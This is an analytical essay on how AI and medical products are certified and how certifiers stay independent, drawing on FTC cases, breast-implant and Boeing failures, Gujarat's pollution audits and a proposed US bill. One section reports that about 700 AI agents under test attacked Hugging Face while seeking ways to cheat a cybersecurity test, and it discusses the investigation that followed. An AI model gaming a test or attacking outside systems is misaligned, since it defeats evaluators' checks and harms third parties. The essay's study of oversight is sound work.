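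In *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), Shah, Halamka and colleagues proposed shared laboratories at universities and health systems. The laboratories would test AI tools on data from many kinds of patients and publish the results, so that a small hospital would not need its own statisticians. Two co-authors were federal health officials. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a private group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, took up the idea and in October 2024 published draft rules for certifying laboratories.

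Critics pointed out that some of the likely laboratories belonged to institutions that also develop AI, and that large technology companies were members of the coalition. A start-up might have to give its product to a competitor's partner for testing. After the change of administration in 2025, the US health department withdrew its support. Jim O'Neill, then the deputy health secretary, said that the coalition did not speak for the government and that big incumbents should not become unofficial regulators of smaller companies.

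The objection is reasonable, but the department did not offer another source of test results. In December 2025 it proposed dropping a rule that makes suppliers of health-record software give hospitals information on how their AI tools were developed and tested. Hospitals would then have less information, and they had no national network of laboratories to turn to.

CHAI has put more effort into hospitals' own procedures. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Joint Commission, the private body that accredits most American hospitals. The guidance covers seven areas, including staff training, monitoring and reporting AI-related safety incidents. The two organisations planned a voluntary certification based on it. URAC, another private health accreditor, opened a programme the same month, with separate tracks for developers and users of AI. URAC calls this accreditation, but in ISO's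 terms it is certification, because URAC assesses the companies and hospitals themselves.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, these programmes cover an organisation's procedures rather than the accuracy of any one tool. They are still useful if the assessor asks to see the local test results, because a hospital has to run the tests to produce them.

Shared laboratories would also help small hospitals, which have too few cases to measure sensitivity well. If ten hospitals each contribute 20 old cases of collapsed lung, a laboratory can test a tool on all 200. A tool with a sensitivity of 95% would miss about 10 of them, and one with a sensitivity of 80% would miss about 40. Pooling cases this way can reveal shortfalls that are too small for any one hospital to detect. However, the combined figure could hide a serious fault at one hospital with unusual equipment, so each hospital should still test the tool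 on its own 20 cases to look for large failures.

### What good evidence of benefit looks like

A tool can be accurate at every hospital and still not help patients, because the benefit also depends on how doctors use it. The best way to find out whether it helps is a randomised trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports one with about 106,000 women in Sweden.

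The trial randomly assigned each woman to one of two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores.

Over the next two years, the researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Screening with AI had found 80.5% of all cancers in its group, compared with 73.8% in the standard group, without raising more false alarms. In earlier results from the same trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

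Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily a benefit, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better guide because they include many of the fast-growing ones that screening should catch. The AI group had 12% fewer of them, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without making screening worse, and weaker evidence that it catches more dangerous cancers. The trial did not test whether fewer women die.

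This is still far better evidence than most AI products have. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certifiers should look at outcomes, a product's effects on people once it is in use, rather than outputs such as benchmark scores. The Swedish trial shows that this is possible when a public screening programme already invites large numbers of people and records what happens to them.

The trial took almost five years from the first woman's enrolment to the final results, several times as long as a general-purpose model usually stays in use. It also tested only one AI product in one country. A legislature could reasonably demand such evidence before a national screening programme relies on AI, but few other products would last that long. Germany's approach to health apps, which combines provisional payment with a deadline for proof, is more realistic for most other products.

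### Marks and warranties for business buyers

Companies buying AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answering questions, want faster checks. Many already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, which gives an accountant's opinion on the supplier's controls over security and related matters. The supplier chooses most of the topics, and the report does not measure how well the product works.

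The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers SOC 2 examinations together with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for agents. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the combination adds technical testing of the agents, with new tests every quarter. This fills the main gap in ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 by requiring someone to test the product itself.

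Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, and warns that customers can mistake a narrow report for a broad endorsement. Suppose a supplier's customer-service agent is certified after passing tests for leaked data and offensive language. It could still give the wrong refund to one customer in ten. A buyer should therefore ask for the list of tests and the agent's scores as well as the certificate.

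A warranty makes a false claim expensive for the seller. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured AI suppliers' performance guarantees since 2018, and the Canadian company Armilla has arranged similar cover since 2023. A supplier might promise that its chatbot will answer 95% of questions correctly. If accuracy falls to 85%, the supplier owes its customer compensation, which the insurer pays.

Like the fire insurers who supported Underwriters Laboratories, the insurer loses money if it believes an inflated claim, so it has good reason to test the chatbot properly before setting a price.

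The protection depends on how the contract defines a correct answer. If the contract measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, the chatbot could stay at 95% on those questions while doing much worse with real customers. An insurer can also cover a poor product and charge a higher premium. Any payout goes to the business that bought the chatbot. If a landlord had a warranty on tenant-screening software and the software wrongly rejected a tenant, the landlord would be paid and the tenant would get nothing.

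### When the government checks the figures

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices misleading advertising but does not approve claims in advance, so its cases show what happens when nobody else has checked a claim. The table also includes a similar case from Texas. All four companies settled, so the accusations against them are the authorities' allegations, not court findings.

| Product | What the company claimed | What the authority alleged |
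|---|---|---|
| Workado's detector of AI-written text (FTC, 2025) | 98% accuracy | 53% accuracy on general writing |
| IntelliVision's face recognition (FTC, 2024) | Training on millions of faces and no racial or gender bias | Training on images of about 100,000 people and too little evidence about bias |
| Evolv's weapon scanners (FTC, 2024) | Detection of weapons while ignoring harmless items | Missed weapons, including a knife later used in a school stabbing |
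| Pieces' medical summaries (Texas, 2024) | Less than one severe error per 100,000 summaries | A figure that was probably inaccurate |

Workado's detector of AI-written text was barely better than chance, though the company advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had built it to recognise AI-written academic work, then sold it for all kinds of writing. A teacher who relied on the advertised figure might have accused honest students of cheating. Anyone with a few hundred essays of known origin could have discovered the problem in an afternoon, but the teacher had little reason to doubt such a precise figure.

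The IntelliVision case was easier to bring because a public benchmark already existed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that developers cannot see, and publishes the results. The FTC noted that IntelliVision's software was not among the 100 best that NIST had tested. NIST does not license or ban anything, but buyers and the FTC can compare its figures with a company's advertising. NIST could do the same for other products that many public bodies buy, such as hiring software and tools that summarise medical notes.

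The FTC's orders mostly govern future conduct. Workado had to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence, tell its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC for several years, but it did not pay a fine. If such orders are the usual penalty, a company may profit from exaggerating until someone complains.

The agency has also become more cautious about AI. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden innovation. That December the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr case concerned what users might do with the tool, not a false claim about how well it worked, so cancelling the order did not weaken the rule that Workado broke. The FTC issued the Workado order in 2025, under the current administration. But it chooses only a few cases a year from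 thousands of products, and its priorities can change with each president.

### Which claims to leave to private bodies

Private testers do well when buyers can compare several of them and quickly notice wrong results. Coding is the best example. A software company can read three rankings, try two models on its own work for a week and switch next month. If Cognition's test favoured its own products, customers would find out without losing much. The government does not need to certify these claims, and its tests would probably be out of date before it published them.

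Claims about AI products for hiring, tenant screening and exam marking are different because the buyer sees only part of the result. An employer, for example, never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. Private laboratories can still run the tests, but a public body should require them, hold the test questions and make the laboratories publish every result. Otherwise the supplier can look for the test most favourable to its product, as companies did on Chatbot Arena, and the applicant has no way to object.

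A private laboratory can measure a medical tool's accuracy and each hospital can confirm it locally, but neither should use accuracy alone to judge whether the tool benefits patients. Whoever pays for the tool, whether a public insurer or a hospital group, is best placed to demand a trial, because it can withhold payment until it sees the results.

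## Keeping certifiers independent of the firms they assess

A hospital group can withhold payment to insist on good evidence, but a company with the same power over its own certifier can use it to get a favourable report. The maker of the X-ray tool chooses the certifier, pays its bill and decides whether to hire it again. Patients have the most to lose from a bad certificate, but they don't pay the certifier and so lack this influence over it.

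Capture occurs when a regulator or certifier comes to favour the interests of those it oversees, and it can happen without a bribe. A certifier may fear losing a client, or need the client's permission to examine the next product. Its staff may hope to work for the client one day. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

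### What it costs to refuse a certificate

Suppose the X-ray tool fails its tests, and its maker is worth $2 million in future profit to the certifier. If the certifier refuses the certificate, the maker has a 50% chance of taking its business elsewhere, so refusing costs the certifier $1 million on average. If the certifier passes the tool, it keeps the client but may face a penalty. With a 5% chance of detection, a $10 million penalty costs it $500,000 on average. The penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make refusal the cheaper choice.

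A certifier that cared only about money would therefore pass a bad product whenever:

chance of losing the client × value of the client > chance of detection × penalty

Although many certifiers care about more than money, those that refuse to certify bad products lose clients to those that don't, so the lenient ones may end up with most of the work.

The penalty includes damages, fines, the loss of a licence and the loss of other clients. Raising it helps only up to a point, because a certifier cannot lose more than it has. One with $5 million to lose would pass the bad tool unless the chance of detection was above 20%, even if the law allowed a $100 million fine. A government can also check more often or make it harder for the client to leave. If the chance of losing the client fell to 5%, refusal would cost only $100,000, and a penalty of just over $2 million would be enough.

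### Breast implants and an invented hip

From 2001, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. At least 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French breast implant maker. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand, which gave staff time to hide the industrial gel they were using in place of approved gel. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. Inspectors from the French medicines agency found the industrial gel in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

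In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland. It held that notified bodies had no general duty under the device law of the time to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They did have to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of when a patient could claim damages to national law.

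The German courts rejected the patient's claim. In France, an appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court ruled that the certifier had been negligent and had to compensate women with the implants. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too.

Nobody has shown that TÜV Rheinland knew about the industrial gel. But a certifier paid by the firm it assesses also has less reason to look hard, since it won't have to refuse a certificate over purchase records it never checked. Unannounced visits cost money and annoy clients. The threat of a penalty was also remote, as the Paris judgment came 11 years after the fraud became public. EU device law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

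In 2012, reporters from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested several notified bodies by asking them about certifying a metal hip implant from an invented Chinese manufacturer. The design resembled an implant that its maker had recalled in 2010 because metal debris was harming patients. According to the reporters, a Czech body found no major problem with the file, and a Slovak body told them it was on the manufacturers' side.

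The reporters approached only some of Europe's notified bodies and stopped before any of them had issued a certificate, so they could not show how common such leniency was. But a manufacturer needs only one lenient body, because a certificate from any of them lets it sell the product throughout the EU. Certifier shopping, in which a manufacturer looks for the certifier most likely to pass its product, is therefore dangerous even if most certifiers are strict.

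### When the assessor works for the company

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised Boeing employees to do some of its checks on the company's aircraft designs because it did not have enough engineers of its own. In ISO's terms, this was much closer to first-party assessment than to certification.

New software on Boeing's 737 MAX could push the nose down in response to a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure. An employee who delays an aircraft risks their career, and so has more to lose than most certification firms do when they risk a single client.

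Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. The agency must also review the assumptions behind critical new design features before it delegates work on them. In 2024 an expert panel the law created found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, because managers could still influence these employees' pay and furlough ranking.

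The FAA also took back the final check of each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. This is a sensible way to restore delegated power, because the FAA can compare what its own inspectors find with what Boeing's find.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are private firms that judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They originally sold ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging borrowers instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Peltzman noticed the same difficulty with selling drug evaluations to doctors.

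Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that wanted top ratings for securities built from home loans could switch to another rating agency if they did not get them. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Some of those ratings were honest mistakes about house prices, but two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues suggest that commercial pressure also played a part. In one, an agency's internal surveillance team judged a type of complex security more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated it. The other found that an agency paid by borrowers and one paid by investors differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the borrower-paid agency had more business at stake.

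In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for their work upfront, so that a bank had to pay even if it disliked the result, but the bank could still choose another agency next time. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, but the final law sent the idea to the financial regulator for study, and it was never introduced.

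### An experiment with factory audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on how to fix the payment problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, many of its most polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their pollution readings to the state regulator. Under the original rules, which looked strict, an auditor could lose its certification for inaccurate reports and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

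Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that auditors made up some of the readings. The regulator distrusted the reports and rarely used them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half of the factories in each region for a new system with four changes:

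1. Each factory had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, which covered the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Near the end of the experiment, the same agency made unannounced visits to a sample of factories still under the old system. It found that 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because very low ones would have looked suspicious. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of the factories broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but standard audits caught only 7%.

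The new system reduced false passes by 80%, from 29% of readings to about 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the factories under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest auditors.

The factories under the new system also cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical variation in readings. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research centre that supported the study, reports a 28% cut in emissions. The dirtiest factories cut the most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them, and honest audits would have achieved little if nobody had acted on them.

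These results fit the payment calculation. A factory could no longer dismiss its auditor over a bad report, so auditors did not lose clients by reporting honestly. Invented readings were also much more likely to be detected. If an auditor invented ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, there was an 89% chance that the agency would check at least one.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They found non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. Rotation alone seems insufficient, since the old system's three-year limit had not kept the auditors honest.

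Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks them, so officials cannot favour anyone. More public inspections would have been a poor substitute. According to a summary of the research on Grantome, a database of grants, extra inspections improved compliance only modestly, and the regulator had to inspect and threaten many more factories to get a few to clean up.

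For the X-ray tool, an AI regulator could copy most of the Gujarat system by having a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests on secret scans. Catastrophic risks are harder to recheck because two teams attacking the same model may honestly find different weaknesses, whereas two teams measuring the same chimney's emissions should get similar numbers. The regulator would therefore have to look for assessors who repeatedly miss what others find, rather than punish a single disagreement.

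### An AI investigation on the developer's terms

An AI evaluator may depend on a developer even if it charges no fee, because it needs access to the developer's models. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with the help of a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research.

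METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free credits, worth about $400,000, to use the company's models. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned that relying on these credits could weaken the investigation. Because they had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and spent only six days on OpenAI's premises, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. According to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used a model from the same family as the models that carried out the attack. If models from one family share blind spots, the analysis could have missed what the attacking models failed to notice or report.

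OpenAI's control over the investigation's terms was probably a bigger problem than the credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent another attack. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report.

METR did secure the right to describe these terms. It states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also extended the visit from two days to six and supplied more data after METR pointed out gaps. But METR acknowledges in a footnote that it was aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement when drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. METR had no fee at stake, but it could lose the chance to investigate the next incident.

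A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for these restrictions. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the public agency that investigates American air crashes, and wanted a law to require this after serious incidents if companies refuse. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's own list of what a thorough investigation needs includes running the models involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

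In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the public supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

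Gyges also points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This is the more serious objection, because a law could require evaluators to disclose personal ties or step aside, but any evaluator will find it hard to be strict with a company that can cut off its access, a power banks do not have over their supervisors.

### How much AI auditors can see

Most evaluators get much less access than METR had. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of 2025 most had only "black-box" access, meaning they could send a model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. Very few had "gray-box" access to some of a model's internal workings, such as its written reasoning, or "white-box" access to its weights. When developers allowed testing before a release, they rarely did so more than a few weeks ahead.

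The public also learned little about the tests. Developers and evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and some developers did not name their evaluators. Outsiders could not tell whether a developer had not disclosed a critical finding or had never allowed the test that would have produced it.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend the second, which requires more access and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. An AI developer that hid evidence as PIP did might therefore get past even a good auditor today.

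Many of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR and the product-testing company UL Solutions, so their support for auditing is unsurprising. But they acknowledge that the field depends on developers, and warn that an auditor may soften its findings to keep its access, even if its fee does not depend on the result. They want progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, but do not recommend a particular one because there is so little evidence.

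### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy changes a different part of the payment calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that does not depend on the result | Removes the direct reward for passing a product | The client can still hire someone else next time |
| Assignment by the regulator | Stops the client from leaving over a bad report | The regulator must know which certifiers are competent |
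| Rotation | Limits how much future business one client can offer | Each new certifier has to learn the client's systems |
| A levy on the industry | Stops the client from withholding the fee | Companies can lobby to keep the levy small |
| Repeat checks | Raise the chance of detection | Some risks are hard to measure twice |
| Liability | Raises the penalty | A certifier can't pay for a catastrophe |

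The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, uses the weakest of these. It forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of a compliance audit. For the IVOs that would assess the largest developers, it leaves conflicts of interest to the Commerce Department's rules, which must cover an IVO's funding and its independence from the AI industry. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on the IVOs' independence. These reports could reveal capture, but they would not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO.

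Assignment would deal with that problem directly and would work even with very few certifiers. If three IVOs shared six developers, a regulator could assign two developers to each and rotate them every few years. But an IVO would have less reason to improve its methods, as with a single regulator for the whole industry. The regulator could restore some of that incentive by hiding flaws in test models and giving more assignments to the IVOs that find more of them.

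Rotation is more expensive for AI than for factory audits, because a new assessor might need months to understand a developer's systems. It has also met resistance in accounting. During the 2002 reforms, three former heads of the US financial regulator spoke in favour of rotating companies' auditors, but Congress did not require it. Rotation should still help when the regulator chooses the next assessor. If the developer chooses, candidates have a reason to show in advance how accommodating they will be.

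Another rule from accounting limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An IVO under a 10% limit would need at least ten clients. There are fewer frontier developers than that, so it would have to find other work, such as auditing smaller AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may need to be higher for frontier AI.

A levy works well with assignment, because the regulator can collect money from all developers and pay whichever assessor it has chosen. Gujarat's central pool worked in a similar way. A levy is less effective without assignment, since a developer could still direct the pool's money to a friendly IVO.

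None of these remedies helps if the law requires auditors to check the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, and making auditors more independent could not have fixed that.

### Insurance instead of chosen auditors

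AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes instead that developers be required to buy liability insurance. Like the fire insurers behind Underwriters Laboratories, the insurers would lose money on their own mistakes, so they would have a reason to hire strict auditors. A developer that ignored the auditors would pay a higher premium or fail to get insurance.

Insurers may also care about risks that each developer neglects. A blog post from the Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses around it. The owner ignores this benefit to the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street takes it into account. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers would gain from paying for safety research that all of them could use.

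The main weakness appears with catastrophic losses. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million a year. If its insurer can pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt, the insurer's own expected loss is only $10 million a year. It would have no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, even if $50 million would remove the risk entirely.

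An insurer also pays only what the developer legally owes. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that AI developers are generally liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. There may be no such precaution for a new kind of accident. Mandatory insurance would therefore need stronger liability law.

Insurers are reluctant to take on the job. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked the government for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers cannot price the risk because they cannot see which models their clients use or whether safety controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years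 to mature, and insurers never developed a good way to verify their clients' security. If AI insurance develops the same way, insurers will set premiums without doing much to make models safer.

The government could act as the insurer. Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory scheme in which developers of models above a computing threshold would pay the government a risk-based price for cover against disasters. A government can survive losses that would bankrupt a private company, but Trout concedes that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Officials would also still need someone to assess each model before they could set the price of its cover.

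Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would share the cost of one another's catastrophic failures. They might then insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and closely monitor any company that took too many risks. The industry's own experts would thus act as inspectors. But the companies would also have a common interest in keeping bad news from the public, so a regulator would need to see whatever they found.

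Mandatory insurance is much better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to replacing auditors for the dangers that the FRONTIER Act covers.

### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct. They would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the Act and the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The Act makes no exception for property losses, so a company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue even a dishonest IVO.

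The case for immunity is that few suitable organisations could operate without it. A single catastrophe could lead to billions of dollars in claims. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI, and that METR has between 21 and 50 staff. An organisation of that size could not pay such claims and might not find an insurer. The organisations most willing to apply for a licence might then be those with the least to lose. An IVO afraid of lawsuits might also fill its reports with so many warnings that readers could not tell which mattered.

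Immunity from lawsuits lowers the expected penalty for approving inadequate safeguards. Suppose an IVO has four clients, each worth $2 million in future profit, so losing its licence would cost it $8 million. Refusing to approve one client's inadequate safeguards costs it $1 million on average, as before. If approving them leads to a catastrophe 1% of the time, and the IVO could then lose another $20 million in court, the threat of lawsuits adds $200,000 to the expected penalty. To deter the approval, the risk of losing the licence must add the other $800,000, which requires a 10% chance of detection. With immunity, that risk must account for the whole $1 million, which requires a 12.5% chance of detection.

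Immunity therefore weakens deterrence only slightly in this example, because lawsuits come only after catastrophes, which are rare. The loss of information may be more serious. In a lawsuit, victims' lawyers can demand an IVO's internal documents and find out whether it overlooked a danger. Under the bill, they could not do so until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The French claims against TÜV Rheinland alleged negligence, so a similar claim against an IVO would fail at that stage.

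Congress could keep enough protection to attract IVOs without going this far. It could let victims sue for gross negligence but cap the damages at a few years of the IVO's fees, which a small organisation could probably insure against. It could also add fines for careless reports. The bill's verification section sets fines only for developers, so a bad IVO mainly risks losing its licence.

That threat works only if someone checks the IVO's findings. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" them, but does not require one. Congress could require these checks for a random fifth of assessments, as in Gujarat, and have a different IVO do them. With a 20% chance of detection, the risk of losing the $8 million licence in the example would deter the IVO even with full immunity.

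### Capture of public regulators

A public regulator does not risk losing clients. A drug company that dislikes the FDA's decision, for example, cannot take its application to another US agency. But officials and their agencies can still depend on industry for money, information and future jobs.

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that now cover more than half the cost of its drug reviews. A company that expects a refusal still has to pay, so the arrangement is safer than letting it choose a private certifier. However, Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry before each renewal. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn's *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. The FRONTIER Act would also charge large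 developers fees to pay for registering them, but would let the Under Secretary set the amount.

The influence of future jobs is harder to control. Tabakovic and Wollmann found in a 2018 study that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. AI regulators would face a stronger temptation, since the companies they oversee can offer much higher salaries. Banning regulators from working for those companies for two years after they leave would reduce that temptation, but might discourage good engineers from joining the agency.

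Brundage and colleagues address the same problem in private auditing, where many of the experts have worked for a developer or own shares in one. They would bar anyone with a direct financial stake in a company from leading its audit, but let recent employees do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. A public agency could use the same rule.

Even an honest certifier can be useless if the public regulator is captured or passive. The 737 MAX shows that public and private failures can reinforce each other. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request. In Gujarat, factory owners asked a court to abolish the private audits, partly because the regulator was not following up on the reports.

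Capture of a public agency can also do more damage, because it affects every company the agency oversees. Brundage and colleagues favour mostly private auditing under public supervision partly for this reason, since it spreads power among institutions that tend to fail in different ways. That advantage disappears if the same agency licenses the auditors, assigns their work and judges its quality. A legislature could give the repeat checks to a separate public body with its own budget and the right to publish its findings.

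## Keeping certificates comparable and up to date

Honest, independent certifiers can still reach different verdicts on the same product because they use different tests, read the law differently or happen to draw easier cases. A company that can choose its certifier benefits from these differences. A correct certificate can also become wrong when the developer updates the product or customers use it in new ways.

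### Five chances to pass

Suppose the law allows a tool that summarises patients' notes to leave out something important in at most 2% of its summaries. Five equally strict laboratories each test the tool on 200 notes and pass it if it makes no more than 4 such mistakes. One company's tool has a true error rate of 2.5%. It averages 5 mistakes per 200 notes, but the number varies by chance, so the tool has about a 44% chance of passing at any one laboratory. If the company tries all five and shows hospitals only the best result, it has a 94% chance of getting at least one pass.

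This kind of certifier shopping works even if no laboratory is lenient. But a ban on second attempts would be unfair, because a tool that makes mistakes only 1.5% of the time would still fail any one laboratory's test about 18% of the time.

With a larger test of 2,000 notes per laboratory, the bad tool's chance of passing falls to about 8% at one laboratory and 35% if the company tries five. The regulator could also make companies register every attempt beforehand, then combine the results. If it counted all five 200-note tests together, the bad tool would pass about 18% of the time and the good one about 92%. Combining results doesn't stop a company from getting a lucky pass at its first laboratory and testing no further, so the tests still need to be large.

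The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to tell one another about refusals. A company could try to avoid a refusal by withdrawing its application once the tests start to go badly, so a disclosure rule should cover withdrawn applications too.

### Different readings of the same law

Certifiers can disagree about what evidence the same device needs. In *"Appropriateness" of Clinical Data Under Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), Oltmanns, D'Agosto and Spitzenberger gave reviewers from eight European notified bodies the same plan for certifying an imaginary pump that inflates a patient's abdomen with gas for keyhole surgery. Two reviewers would have accepted bench tests and other non-clinical data, and two more might have. The other four wanted clinical data of some kind, but disagreed about when data from other devices would be acceptable.

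The researchers had planned to approach every notified body, but stopped after eight because the answers already showed that the bodies didn't understand the law in the same way. When the researchers asked the reviewers to set the law aside and use common sense, six of the eight said that non-clinical data would be enough. Most of the disagreement was therefore about what the law required rather than how dangerous the pump was. A regulator could settle that by publishing an answer. Until it does, a company that wants to avoid an expensive clinical study has a strong reason to look for a reviewer who won't ask for one.

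Certifiers also differ in how often they refuse applications. Dobrzynska, Rejon-Parrilla and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Notified Bodies reveals very limited use of conditional certification*, asked about certificates for high-risk devices from 2012 to 2021. One notified body had issued 563 and refused none, while another had issued about 1,000 and refused about 200, or one application in six.

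Only 13 of the 40 bodies replied, and some of the figures are estimates. The stricter body may also have received weaker applications or more unusual devices. Still, a company with a weak application would have preferred the more lenient body if it had known these figures.

A single certifier can also be inconsistent. In interviews for *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, many participants, including notified bodies, reported that interpretations varied within organisations as well as between them. An investor complained that "you talk to different people, you get different answers".

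### New York City's hiring audits

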